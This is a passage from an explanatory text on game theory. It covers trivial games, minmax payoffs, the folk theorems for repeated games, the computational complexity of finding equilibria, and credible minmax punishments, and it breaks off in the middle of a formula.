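Social psychologists had studied one-sided power of this kind decades earlier. In John Thibaut and Harold Kelley's interdependence theory, a player's "fate control" is the effect of that player's choice on the other's average payoff. Wildschut and Insko (2025) give an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*. The row player's payoffs average 70 in one column and 30 in the other, so the column player's fate control is 40. Competing always earns the row player 20 more than cooperating, so the best-response payoffs are 80 and 40, which also differ by 40.

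But the two measures agree only when a player gains the same amount by choosing the better action in every column. Suppose the row player gets 2 or 0 in the left column and 1 in either row of the right column. Both columns average 1, so the opponent has no fate control, but the best response earns 2 on the left and 1 on the right. If the left column gives 1 or 0 instead, its average falls to 0.5 and the opponent has fate control. The best response now earns 1 in both columns, which makes the game trivial. The measures differ because fate control is the opponent's effect on a player who chooses each action equally often, while Dargaj and Simonsen's definition concerns a player who plays a best response.

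Wildschut and Insko describe an earlier experiment by John Schopler and colleagues that used a one-sided game. The more powerful player received 42 for competing and 33 for cooperating, whatever the other did, so the game was trivial for that player. The weaker player's best response earned 57 or 27, depending on the powerful player's choice. People in the powerful position competed more than people who played a Prisoner's Dilemma. This doesn't show that immunity to punishment was the cause, because the more powerful players again competed more when Wildschut and Insko later gave 398 students games in which each side could affect the other's payoff. The students also played only one round, so nobody could reward or punish earlier choices.

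### Unrelated uses of "trivial"

In work on learning in games, "trivial" often refers to a zero-sum game whose payoffs to the row player have the form

A_jk = a_j + b_k

so that each payoff is the sum of a number for the row and a number for the column. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, use the word in this sense because each player then has a dominant action. The row player picks the row with the largest a_j, and the column player, who wants the row player to earn little, picks the column with the smallest b_k.

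*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) uses the term "trivial" in a proof that multiplicative weights updates, a learning rule that gives more probability to actions with higher past payoffs, is chaotic in zero-sum games. The proof tracks how quickly sets of nearby starting points spread out, and the quantity responsible for the spreading is zero only when the payoff matrix is trivial. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) applies the same notion to games that are not zero-sum.

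Cheung and Piliouras's sense of "trivial" and Dargaj and Simonsen's differ on both of Fortnow and Whang's examples. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player's payoffs are 3 and 0 in the top row and 4 and 1 in the bottom row. Each payoff is the sum of a number for its row (0 for the top, 1 for the bottom) and a number for its column (3 for the left, 0 for the right), so the matrix is additive. A zero-sum game with these payoffs is therefore trivial in Cheung and Piliouras's sense but non-trivial for the row player in Dargaj and Simonsen's. An additive matrix is trivial for the row player in both senses only when all the column numbers are equal.

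Matching Pennies is trivial by Dargaj and Simonsen's definition, but it is as far from additive as a game with payoffs between −1 and 1 can be. Cheung and Piliouras measure a matrix's distance from additive by subtracting a number from each row and each column, chosen to make the difference between the largest and smallest remaining entries as small as possible. That smallest difference is the distance, and with payoffs between −1 and 1 it is at most 2. In Matching Pennies, the two cells where the coins match total 4 more than the other two. Subtracting row and column numbers can't change this, so the largest and smallest entries always differ by at least 2, and the distance is exactly 2.

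*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses the term in a third way, calling a game trivial if no player's payoff depends on the other players' actions. Such a game is also trivial for every player in Dargaj and Simonsen's sense, but the reverse doesn't hold, as Matching Pennies shows. The 2021 paper also states that every mixed strategy in these games is an equilibrium, which is true only if a player's own action doesn't affect their payoff either. In the game that pays 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, for example, the bottom row is never a best response, so not every strategy is an equilibrium.

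### Testing a payoff matrix

To test whether a game is trivial for player 1, Dargaj and Simonsen scan each column for player 1's largest payoff and compare the results. In the symmetric three-action game from Hargreaves Heap and Seven, the best-response payoffs against x, y and z are 8, 9 and 7. The maximum payoff, 9, exceeds the pure minmax, 7, so the game is non-trivial. The scan reads each of player 1's payoffs once, so its running time is O(|A_1| · |A_2|), at most proportional to the number of cells. It needs no linear program because the pure minmax involves no probabilities.

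The definitions imply that a correct test must sometimes read every payoff. Suppose a game is trivial, the opponent has at least two actions, and a test has left one payoff unread. If that payoff were larger than all the others, its column would have the highest best-response payoff and the game would be non-trivial. The test therefore can't declare the game trivial until it has read that payoff too. A test can sometimes establish non-triviality with fewer readings, by reading one complete column and finding a larger payoff outside it.

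### How common trivial games are

If the payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution and the opponent has at least two actions, the probability of a trivial game is zero. A trivial game requires the best-response payoffs against any two of the opponent's actions to be equal, but these payoffs come from different columns and are drawn separately. *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (2020) notes that ties have zero probability when the distribution has no atoms (single values with positive probability). If the opponent has only one action, the game is always trivial.

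The same issue of ties arises in standard catalogues of small games. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) recounts that Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified two-by-two games in 1966 by how each player ranks the four outcomes, without allowing ties, and that Niall Fraser and Marc Kilgour added games with ties in 1986. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) lists 78 games without ties and 726 with ties allowed, treating games as the same if they differ only in the labels of the players or actions. None of the 78 is trivial for either player, because each player's highest payoff appears only once and so can be earned against only one of the opponent's two actions.

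With ties allowed, a player can rank four outcomes in 75 ways. It follows from the definitions that the game is trivial for that player in 17 of these rankings, the ones where the highest payoff appears in both columns. Of these, 12 have exactly two outcomes tied for first place, four have three, and one has all four.

Ties are common in practice because people often assign payoffs from a short list, such as win, lose and draw. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) likewise points out that payoffs in many applications are integers or have some other structure. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether each payoff is 0 or 1. The player has n actions and the opponent has m. A column contains no 1 with probability 2^−n, so all m columns contain at least one with probability (1 − 2^−n)^m. The game is then trivial with a maximum payoff of 1. It is also trivial if every payoff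 is 0, which has probability 2^−nm. The definitions therefore give

probability of a trivial game = (1 − 2^−n)^m + 2^−nm

A two-by-two game is trivial for a given player with probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8. If the two players' coin flips are independent, the game is trivial for both with probability 25/64, for exactly one with probability 30/64, and for neither with probability 9/64.

More actions for the player make a trivial game more likely, because each column has more chances to contain a 1. More actions for the opponent usually make it less likely. When both have ten actions, the player's actions have the larger effect, and the probability of a trivial game is about 99%. If the player has n actions, the opponent would need around 2^n, or about a thousand when n is 10, to reduce that probability to 37%.

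In *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) study n-by-n games in which each payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Part of their argument uses the probability that every row of a player's matrix contains a 1, which is (1 − (1 − p)^n)^n. They need this probability because a profile is an equilibrium if neither player could get more than 0 by changing action.

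The same formula gives the probability that every column contains a 1. In a game with 100 actions on each side, the probability of a trivial game is about 99.7% if a tenth of the payoffs are 1, 55% if a twentieth are, and less than one in a million if a fiftieth are. In the last case, the opponent almost always has an action that rules out a win.

Most games with continuous payoffs are non-trivial because ties are rare, but that doesn't mean the opponent has much influence. If winning with Paper gave a payoff of 1.001 instead of 1, Rock-Paper-Scissors would be non-trivial, but an opponent could raise the best-response payoff by only 0.001. The difference between M_i and the pure minmax measures this influence.

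For payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average difference between M_i and the pure minmax follows from their definitions. The best-response payoff in a single column is below x with probability x^n, so the pure minmax is above x with probability (1 − x^n)^m. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the average pure minmax. The average of M_i is nm/(nm + 1). In a two-by-two game, the average pure minmax is 8/15 and the average of M_i is 4/5, a difference of about 0.27. The difference is about 0.24 with ten actions each and about 0.05 with a hundred each.

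### What changes if the opponent can randomise

Far fewer games would be trivial if the definition compared M_i with the mixed minmax. A game would then be trivial only if some single action earns the player M_i against everything the opponent can do. If such an action exists, the opponent can't hold the player below M_i. Otherwise, each of the player's actions earns less than M_i against at least one of the opponent's actions. If the opponent then chooses among all their actions with equal probability, each of the player's actions earns less than M_i on average, so the mixed minmax is below M_i.

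In Rock-Paper-Scissors no action wins against everything, so the game is non-trivial. An opponent who always plays Rock lets the player earn 1 every round, while one who plays all three actions equally often holds the player to 0 on average. If the opponent plays Rock half the time and each of the other actions a quarter of the time, the best response is Paper, which earns 1/4 on average.

Matching Pennies becomes non-trivial for the same reason. Of the four games in the table of actions and payoffs, only the one with 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row remains trivial. This stricter property is also easy to test by looking for a row in which every payoff is M_i.

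With fair coin flips between 0 and 1, some row consists entirely of 1s with probability 1 − (1 − 2^−m)^n, and again every payoff may be 0. The resulting probabilities are:

| Player's actions (n) | Opponent's actions (m) | Trivial with pure minmax | Trivial with mixed minmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 67.2% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
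| 2 | 10 | 5.6% | 0.2% |

In large square games, whether the opponent can change the best-response payoff usually depends on whether the minmax lets the opponent randomise. When each player has ten actions, the opponent can almost always change that payoff if randomising is allowed, and almost never if it isn't.

Dargaj and Simonsen leave open whether their results extend to mixed strategies. In Matching Pennies, every pure strategy has a best response, but Fortnow and Whang had already constructed a randomising opponent against which no strategy is optimal.

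## Why the minmax is the floor, and which payoffs above it can be sustained

In an infinitely repeated game, no Nash equilibrium gives a player less than their minmax. This floor is the pure minmax if nobody randomises and the mixed minmax if players can randomise independently. Conversely, the folk theorem shows that repetition can sustain almost any feasible payoff profile above the floor if players are patient enough.

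### Why no equilibrium pays less

Suppose first that all players use pure strategies. The opponent's strategy then determines what the opponent will do after every history, so player i can best-respond in every round. This earns player i at least the pure minmax in each round, and therefore at least that much in the long run, under limit-of-means or discounting. Strategies that give player i less are not an equilibrium, because player i could gain by switching to best-responding in every round.

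This argument holds even if player i doesn't know the opponent's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no alternative strategy gives player i a higher payoff while the opponent's strategy stays fixed, and one of those alternatives is to play a best response to the opponent in every round.

If players randomise, the opponents' strategies determine only the probabilities of their next actions. A best response to those probabilities gives player i an expected payoff of at least the mixed minmax. Under discounting, this completes the proof, because the expected long-run payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs in each round. For limit-of-means, Sorin adds a step because actual payoffs can differ from expected ones. The difference between the actual and expected payoff in a round is bounded, has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the differences in other rounds. By the law of large numbers,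 the average difference then tends to zero with probability 1, so player i's long-run average is at least the mixed minmax.

If several opponents secretly share random numbers, the floor is the correlated minmax instead.

*Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) defines separate sets of individually rational payoffs for the pure and mixed minmax. These sets coincide in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can differ greatly in other games.

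### The Nash folk theorem

By the folk theorem, under limit-of-means, every feasible and individually rational payoff profile is the payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, well before anyone published it. Dargaj and Simonsen adapt their version from a 1981 survey by Robert Aumann.

The proof constructs the equilibrium. Take the profile (11/3, 1) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives the column player only the minmax. It is one third of (3, 3) plus two thirds of (4, 0), so the players can achieve it by repeating a cycle of (C, C), (D, C), (D, C). The row player averages (3 + 4 + 4)/3 = 11/3 and the column player averages (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. Any profile with rational weights has a cycle like this. For irrational weights, the players can play longer and longer cycles whose averages approach the target.

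The strategies also need a punishment. Everyone follows the cycle until somebody deviates. If player i deviates first, the others switch permanently to the actions that hold player i to the minmax. If several players deviate in the same round, a fixed order determines which of them to punish.

A player who deviates may gain in that round, but a single round has no effect on a limit-of-means payoff. From then on, the player gets at most the minmax per round, which is no more than the cycle's average payoff. Deviating therefore doesn't help, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

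When the punishment requires randomising, Sorin again uses the law of large numbers. For each action that the punished player uses infinitely often, the average payoff over those rounds tends to that action's expected payoff against the punishment, which is at most the mixed minmax. But Sorin points out that the cycle itself must be deterministic. If players were supposed to randomise during it, the others couldn't tell from a single action whether somebody had deviated.

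The theorem allows very wasteful equilibria. Sorin mentions a plan in which two players are friendly only in rounds whose number is prime. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players would cooperate in infinitely many rounds and still average a payoff of only 1, because primes become so rare.

The proof does not ask whether the punishers would want to carry out the threat.

A long-run payoff profile is feasible when the players' average payoffs converge. Dargaj and Simonsen state that every long-run payoff profile is feasible, but this can fail under the limit inferior when the averages don't converge. Suppose that in Matching Pennies the coins match for one round, differ for two, match for four and so on. Each player's average keeps returning to about −1/3, so the limit-of-means profile is (−1/3, −1/3). This profile isn't feasible, because feasible payoffs in this game add up to 0.

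A profile of the players' limit inferior average payoffs can fall below the feasible set but never above it, because along some sequence of rounds all the averages converge, and their limits form a feasible profile that gives each player at least their limit inferior. Sorin ensures that the profile is feasible by requiring the averages to converge in equilibrium. The results below are the same with or without this requirement.

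### The sustainable region of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The feasible profiles of the Prisoner's Dilemma fill a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4). Its diagonals are perpendicular, with lengths 2√2 and 4√2, so its area is half their product, or 8.

Both players' minmax is 1, so the equilibrium payoffs are the part of this quadrilateral where neither player gets less than 1. The edge from (3, 3) to (4, 0) crosses the second player's minmax at (11/3, 1), and by symmetry the other edge gives (1, 11/3). The sustainable region has corners (1, 1), (11/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 11/3). The minmax condition removes two triangles, each with base 8/3, height 1 and area 4/3. This leaves an area of 16/3, which is two thirds of the feasible area.

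In Harsanyi's game from the linear programming example, the region of equilibrium payoffs depends heavily on whether players can randomise. The pure minmax is 2 for both players, while the mixed minmax is 3/2 for the row player and 8/5 for the column player. With pure strategies, the region is a triangle with corners (2, 2), (7/3, 2) and (2, 5/2). With mixed strategies, the corners are (1.5, 1.6), (2.6, 1.6) and (1.5, 3.25), and the area is about eleven times larger. The players can still follow a deterministic cycle in the added equilibria, but the threat of a randomised punishment lets them sustain lower payoffs.

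### How patient the players must be

Under discounting, the gain from a single round counts, so the punishment has to outweigh it. Suppose the players repeat one action profile forever, which pays player i an amount v in every round. Let d be the best-response payoff against the others' actions in this profile, and let m be the minmax, which is lower than d. A player who deviates at once gets d in the first round and at most m in every later round, for a total discounted payoff of at most

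(1 − δ)d + δm

The deviation doesn't pay if this is at most v. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (d − v) / (d − m)

Deviating later multiplies both the gain and the loss by the same power of δ, so the condition is the same. It must hold for every player.

For cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, d = 4, v = 3 and m = 1, so δ must be at least 1/3. This matches the earlier result for grim trigger, because defecting forever is the minmax punishment in this game. If δ is the probability of another round, the game must last at least one and a half rounds on average.

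The formula can be applied to the other examples:

| Profile repeated forever | d | v | m | Condition on δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma:** (C, C) | 4 | 3 | 1 | At least 1/3 |
| **Stag Hunt:** (Stag, Stag) | 3 | 3 | 1 | None |
| **Deadlock:** (C, C) | 3 | 1 | 2 | At least 2, so impossible |
| **Two firms:** 3 units each, capacity 6 | 20.25 | 18 | 9 | At least 1/5 |

In the Stag Hunt, players can sustain (Stag, Stag) however impatient they are, because it is an equilibrium of the stage game. In Deadlock, mutual cooperation cannot be sustained because it gives each player less than the minmax payoff.

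The last row uses Hargreaves Heap and Seven's two firms, which earn 18 each if each produces 3 units and 16 each in equilibrium. A firm that deviates would produce 4.5 units and earn 20.25. The rival can then punish it by producing its full capacity of 6 units, which limits the deviator to 9. With a capacity of 12, the rival could reduce the deviator's profit to 0, and a δ of 1/9 would be enough. If the firms could threaten only to return to equilibrium, δ would need to be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Spare capacity therefore helps the firms keep prices high, if each believes the other would use it.

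A path whose payoffs vary can require more patience than a constant one, because the temptation to deviate may be greatest just before a bad stretch. Suppose the players of the Prisoner's Dilemma alternate between (C, C) and (D, C), which gives them long-run averages of 3.5 and 1.5. The column player faces two temptations:

- Before a (D, C) round, the column player expects 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, worth 3δ/(1 + δ). Defecting from then on gives 1 in every round, so δ must be at least 1/2.
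- Before a (C, C) round, following the path is worth 3/(1 + δ), while deviating is worth 4 − 3δ. Here δ must be at least (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77.

The row player needs a δ of only about 0.26, so the column player's 0.77 decides.

The three-round cycle that averages (11/3, 1) cannot be sustained under discounting at any δ below 1. After the (C, C) round, the column player expects payoffs of 0, 0, 3, repeating, with a discounted average of 3δ²/(1 + δ + δ²) per round, which is always less than the 1 per round from defecting. Under limit-of-means, the same cycle is part of an equilibrium, because the column player averages exactly 1 whether they follow the cycle or defect.

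Discounting therefore changes the folk theorem. Sorin shows that as δ approaches 1, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the full set of feasible and individually rational profiles if there are only two players, or if some feasible profile gives every player strictly more than the minmax. With three or more players the second condition can fail. Sorin gives an example in which player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column and player 3 has no choice to make:

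| Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

Players 1 and 2 divide one unit between them in every round, so one gains only what the other loses. The profile (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is individually rational, and it is feasible because the players could alternate between (Bottom, Right) and (Bottom, Left). It is an equilibrium payoff under limit-of-means. But under discounting, players 1 and 2 must each toss a fair coin in every round, however patient they are, so all four cells are equally likely and player 3 gets only 1/4. Players 1 and 2 would lose nothing on average by helping player 3, but any predictable pattern would let one of them exploit the other.

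### If the players know when the game will end

A fixed last round can remove every equilibrium with payoffs above the minmax. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it makes mutual defection in every round the only equilibrium outcome, however many rounds there are. If an equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which cooperation could happen. A player who was supposed to cooperate in that round would gain by defecting. The other player couldn't punish this, because both were going to defect in all later rounds anyway, which already gives each of them only the minmax payoff.

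Sorin proves this for every game in which all stage-game equilibria give each player exactly the mixed minmax payoff. Harsanyi's game is another example. Its only equilibrium is mixed and gives payoffs of (1.5, 1.6), so when the players know which round is last, the set of sustainable payoffs shrinks from the larger triangle to that one corner.

The Stag Hunt behaves differently because (Stag, Stag) is an equilibrium that gives each hunter 3, above the minmax of 1. The hunters can agree to hunt stag in the last several rounds, but to hunt hare in those rounds if anyone has deviated earlier. Nobody gains by deviating in the final rounds, and a player who deviates earlier gets 2 less in each of them. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved a general version of this result in 1987. If each player has some stage-game equilibrium that gives them more than their minmax, the equilibrium payoffs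 of the finitely repeated game approach the full set that the folk theorem allows as the number of rounds grows.

### What triviality rules out

If a game is trivial for a player, the player's pure minmax equals their maximum payoff. A pure-strategy equilibrium of the repeated game can't give that player less than the minmax, so it must give them exactly the maximum.

Repeated Matching Pennies has no pure-strategy equilibrium, because both players would have to average at least 1, but their payoffs add up to 0 in every round. The same is true of Rock-Paper-Scissors. With mixed strategies, the floor in both games falls to (0, 0), which is feasible, and randomising evenly in every round is an equilibrium. No equilibrium can give any other payoffs, since one player can average more than 0 only if the other averages less.

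More generally, if a game is trivial for both players, the repeated game has a pure-strategy equilibrium exactly when some cell gives both players their maximum payoffs. Such a cell is already an equilibrium of the stage game. If there is no such cell, then in every round at least one player gets less than their maximum. Since there are only finitely many cells, the two players' averages can't both reach their maximums.

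When a game is trivial for only one player, that player may or may not be willing to help the other in repeated play. In a repeated version of the game from Schopler's experiment, any pure-strategy equilibrium must give the powerful player the maximum of 42 on average, so that player would compete in almost every round. The powerful player could reward the weaker one, but would get nothing in return. In Fortnow and Whang's one-sided game, by contrast, the column player always gets 0 and so doesn't mind helping, and the row player can average anything from 0 to 1.

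An equilibrium can pay a player more than the pure minmax only if the game is non-trivial for that player, because the player's maximum payoff must then be higher than the minmax. But non-triviality isn't enough. Deadlock is non-trivial for both players, but each has a minmax of 2, so an equilibrium must pay them at least 4 in total. The payoffs add up to 4 at (D, D) but to only 3 or 2 in the other cells, because a player who rewards the other by cooperating loses more than the other gains. The only equilibrium payoff is therefore (2, 2), and the players must defect in almost every round.

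In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, hunting stag together rewards both players at once. The feasible payoffs form a triangle with corners (3, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The minmax is 1 for both players, so the equilibrium payoffs fill the region with corners (1, 1), (7/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 7/3). This region is again two thirds of the feasible area, which is a coincidence.

With pure strategies, the running examples fall into three groups:

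| Game | Floor | Equilibrium payoffs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching Pennies, Rock-Paper-Scissors** | (1, 1) | None | Trivial |
| **Deadlock** | (2, 2) | Only (2, 2) | Non-trivial, nothing above the floor |
| **Stag Hunt** | (1, 1) | Region up to (3, 3) | Non-trivial, equilibria above the floor |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | (1, 1) | Region up to (3, 3) | Non-trivial, equilibria above the floor |

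Dargaj and Simonsen give a fast test for player 1's class. It plots each cell's payoffs as a point, draws the smallest convex polygon containing them all, and keeps only the part where both players get at least their pure minmax. If nothing is left, the repeated game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. If some remaining point gives player 1 more than the minmax, some equilibrium does too. For a payoff matrix with n rows and m columns, the test takes O(nm log nm) time, only slightly longer than checking whether the game is trivial.

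### Finding an equilibrium with two players

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-round game appears to be hard even with two players. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding an approximate fixed point of the kind in Nash's proof. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast way to solve every problem in the class, but nobody knows of such an algorithm.

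Computing an equilibrium is easier when the game is repeated. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to find an equilibrium of any two-player repeated game with average payoffs in polynomial time. *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013) describes the method as first using linear programming to find the mixed minmax punishment for each player, then looking for a mixture of cells that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs. A suitable mixture always exists because a stage-game equilibrium gives each player at least the mixed minmax, but the algorithm doesn't need to find that equilibrium. The resulting strategies need only a finite number of internal states.

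Andersen and Conitzer noticed that players rarely need the harshest possible punishment, only one bad enough to make a player regret deviating. Their algorithm picks a few of each punisher's actions at random, has the punisher play each with equal probability, and calculates the deviator's best-response payoff. It then searches for a single cell that gives every player a payoff at least as high as they would get when punished.

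The algorithm works well on random games. If payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a player who mixes enough actions holds the opponent's average payoff close to 1/2 for every response, and about one cell in four gives both players more than that, so the algorithm can succeed after reading a small part of a large matrix. It usually fails on zero-sum games, where each player must receive exactly the value of the game and a random punishment is unlikely to be harsh enough. In experiments on standard families of two-player games, it was faster than linear programming on random games and the traveller's dilemma, but slower on several others, including Bertrand competition and majority voting. Andersen and Conitzer suggest running both methods at once, which never takes more than twice the work of linear programming alone.

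### Why a third player makes it harder

With three or more players, even the punishment is hard to calculate if the punishers must randomise independently. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved this in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007; journal version 2010) using the problem of colouring each node of a graph red, green or blue so that no two connected nodes share a colour. Deciding whether a graph can be coloured this way is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing so could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

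In this game, players 1 and 2 each name a node and a colour. Player 3 picks one of them and guesses which node that player named. Player 3 gets 1 for a correct guess, and also gets 1 if the other two give different colours to the same node or the same colour to two connected nodes. Otherwise player 3 gets 0.

If the graph has a valid colouring, players 1 and 2 can both use it and choose their nodes at random. They never expose themselves, so player 3 can only guess and wins with probability 1/n. If the graph has no valid colouring, either one player chooses some node often enough for player 3 to profit by guessing it, or both spread their choices so evenly that they sometimes expose themselves. Borgs and colleagues show that player 3 then earns at least 1/n + 1/(3n²), provided that n is at least 4. Anyone who could calculate the minmax accurately enough could therefore tell whether the graph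 has a valid colouring.

With a shared coin, players 1 and 2 could pick the same random node each time and always call it red. Their choices would never conflict, even if the graph had no valid colouring, so the correlated minmax is 1/n for every graph.

Even if the minmax is hard to calculate, there may still be a fast way to find equilibria. Borgs and colleagues note that the players might be able to use a different punishment, as they do in Andersen and Conitzer's algorithm. To rule this out, Borgs and colleagues take any game and add a "kibitzer", a player who criticises the others' play. In each round, the kibitzer names one player and an alternative action. That player pays the kibitzer the extra amount the alternative would have earned them in the original game, or receives the difference if it would have earned less. These payments replace the original payoffs, and the other players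 get nothing.

Suppose two players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a kibitzer present. The kibitzer can name the row player and the action D, which would have earned that player 4 instead of 3, and collect the difference of 1. The players can avoid such losses only by playing an equilibrium of the original game.

The proof that they must do so in every round has three steps:

1. Each original player can secure an expected payoff of at least 0 by best-responding, in the original game, to the others' current probabilities. No alternative action would then have been better.
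2. The kibitzer can also secure 0, by naming player 1 and drawing the alternative from the same probabilities that player 1 uses. Since all payoffs add up to 0, every equilibrium of the repeated game pays everyone exactly 0.
3. If the original players were ever not in equilibrium, the kibitzer could name a profitable alternative in that round and return to copying player 1 afterwards. This would give the kibitzer more than 0 overall, which contradicts the second step.

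Finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is therefore at least as hard as finding one of a two-player game with a single round. The folk theorem doesn't help here because only one payoff profile, 0 for everyone, is feasible and individually rational. The result also holds for approximate equilibria and for games whose payoffs are all −1, 0 or 1.

The construction still works when some payoff profiles lie strictly above the floor. Borgs and colleagues show this by giving all players an extra option that slightly reduces everyone else's payoffs without reducing their own. Profiles strictly above the floor then exist, but the new punishments are too weak to make approximate equilibria easier to find.

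These results concern the worst case. Andersen and Conitzer's algorithm also works on most random three-player games, where about one cell in eight gives all three players a payoff above 1/2.

Halpern and colleagues accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute the conclusion. They argue that if it matters that equilibria are hard to compute, this is partly because the players themselves have limited computing power. They therefore consider only deviations that a player could compute in polynomial time. They also let players remember private information, such as an encryption key, which the earlier model didn't allow.

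Their algorithm starts from a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, a probability distribution over action profiles in which a player who learns only their own part has no reason to change it. Linear programming can find one quickly. The players follow a fixed cycle of action profiles with nearly the same average payoffs. If a player deviates, the others use their moves to send public keys, treating some actions as 0 and the rest as 1. One of them encrypts a random seed and sends it to the other punishers in the same way. They all generate the same apparently random numbers from this seed and use them to coordinate the punishment forever.

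The secret seed gives the punishers the shared coin that makes the colouring game easy. It also makes the kibitzer's game easy, because the original players can draw their actions from a correlated equilibrium instead of having to find a Nash equilibrium of the original game. No alternative action is then profitable on average, so the kibitzer earns nothing.

For any fixed number of players and bounded payoffs, Halpern and colleagues prove that this method finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time when δ is close enough to 1. The proof assumes that public-key encryption is secure. A player with unlimited computing power could recover the seed from the public messages and predict the punishers' actions, so the hardness result still applies to such players.

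## Making minmax punishments credible

The Nash folk theorem relies on a threat to hold a deviator to the minmax forever. In some games nobody would want to carry out that threat. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, use a game with these payoffs:

| Costly punishment | Hold | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
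| **Strike** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Hold is dominant. It earns 1 against Hold and 0 against Strike, so each player's minmax payoff is 0, with or without randomising. A player can punish the other only by striking, which lowers the victim's payoff by 1 per round and the punisher's by 3.

Suppose the column player threatens to strike forever if the row player deviates. If the row player deviates and then holds, striking gives the column player −2 in every round, while holding would secure at least 0. The row player therefore has no reason to believe the threat. No Nash equilibrium gives a player less than the minmax, so the play after the deviation is not an equilibrium and the strategies are not subgame-perfect.

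### Threatening only a stage-game equilibrium

James Friedman avoided the problem in 1971 with a milder threat. After a deviation, everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game. Each player is then playing a best response in every round, and nothing they do affects later rounds, so nobody gains by stopping the punishment. Economists call this a Nash threat. As Fudenberg and Maskin state the theorem, patient players can sustain any feasible profile that gives every player strictly more than the chosen stage-game equilibrium.

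The equilibrium payoff therefore replaces the minmax as the floor. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock, the Stag Hunt or Harsanyi's game, because each has an equilibrium that gives both players exactly their mixed minmax. But it matters a lot for Hargreaves Heap and Seven's two firms, which earn 16 each in equilibrium but can hold each other to 0 if each has a capacity of 12. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that Friedman's theorem does not cover the Stackelberg outcome of such a game, in which one firm produces as if it had committed first and the other responds. Here the leader would produce 6 units and the follower 3, for profits of 18 and 9, and the follower's 9 is above the minmax of 0 but below the equilibrium profit of 16.

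In the costly punishment game, the only equilibrium gives both players 1, the highest payoff in the matrix. No payoff profile is higher, so Friedman's theorem establishes no additional equilibrium payoffs for the repeated game.

### Finite punishments

In the 1970s, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Ariel Rubinstein, proved a subgame-perfect folk theorem for players who do not discount, with the minmax as the lower bound on payoffs. The others minmax a deviator only long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating, and then everyone returns to the original path. A player who refuses to punish is punished next, and so is anyone who refuses to punish that player.

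Under limit-of-means payoffs, a finite punishment does not lower the punishers' long-run average payoff. A deviator could gain only by deviating infinitely often, and each deviation triggers a punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin note that a weak inequality is enough under this criterion, so the theorem covers profiles that give a player exactly the minmax payoff. Proofs about computable strategies use the same kind of finite punishment.

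Rubinstein also considered the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals and so gives weight to every round. Under this criterion, each punishment has to be longer than the one it enforces. Suppose that in each round of the costly punishment game a public draw tells both players to hold with probability 3/4 and to strike with probability 1/4, for an average payoff of 1/2. A player who holds when the draw says strike gains 1. Holding that player to 0 for three rounds outweighs the gain, but the punisher loses 2 in each of those rounds. To make the punisher carry out the punishment, the other player has to threaten 17 rounds of punishment, and enforcing those 17 rounds takes a threat of 87. The length grows about fivefold at each step.

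Discounting limits how severe a punishment can be, however long it lasts. With δ = 0.99, the required lengths in this example are 3, 18 and 187 rounds, but no punishment is severe enough to enforce the 187 rounds. A player who is supposed to strike for that long would rather hold at once, earn 1, and get 0 forever after. With δ = 0.9, even three rounds of striking can't be enforced. Fudenberg and Maskin show that no δ below 1 is high enough to enforce every punishment in the chain.

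### Two players who punish each other

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replace the chain with a single punishment. After any deviation, the players minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original path. A deviation during the punishment restarts it.

In the costly punishment game, one round in which both players strike is enough. At the start of that round, each player expects

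−(1 − δ) + δ/2

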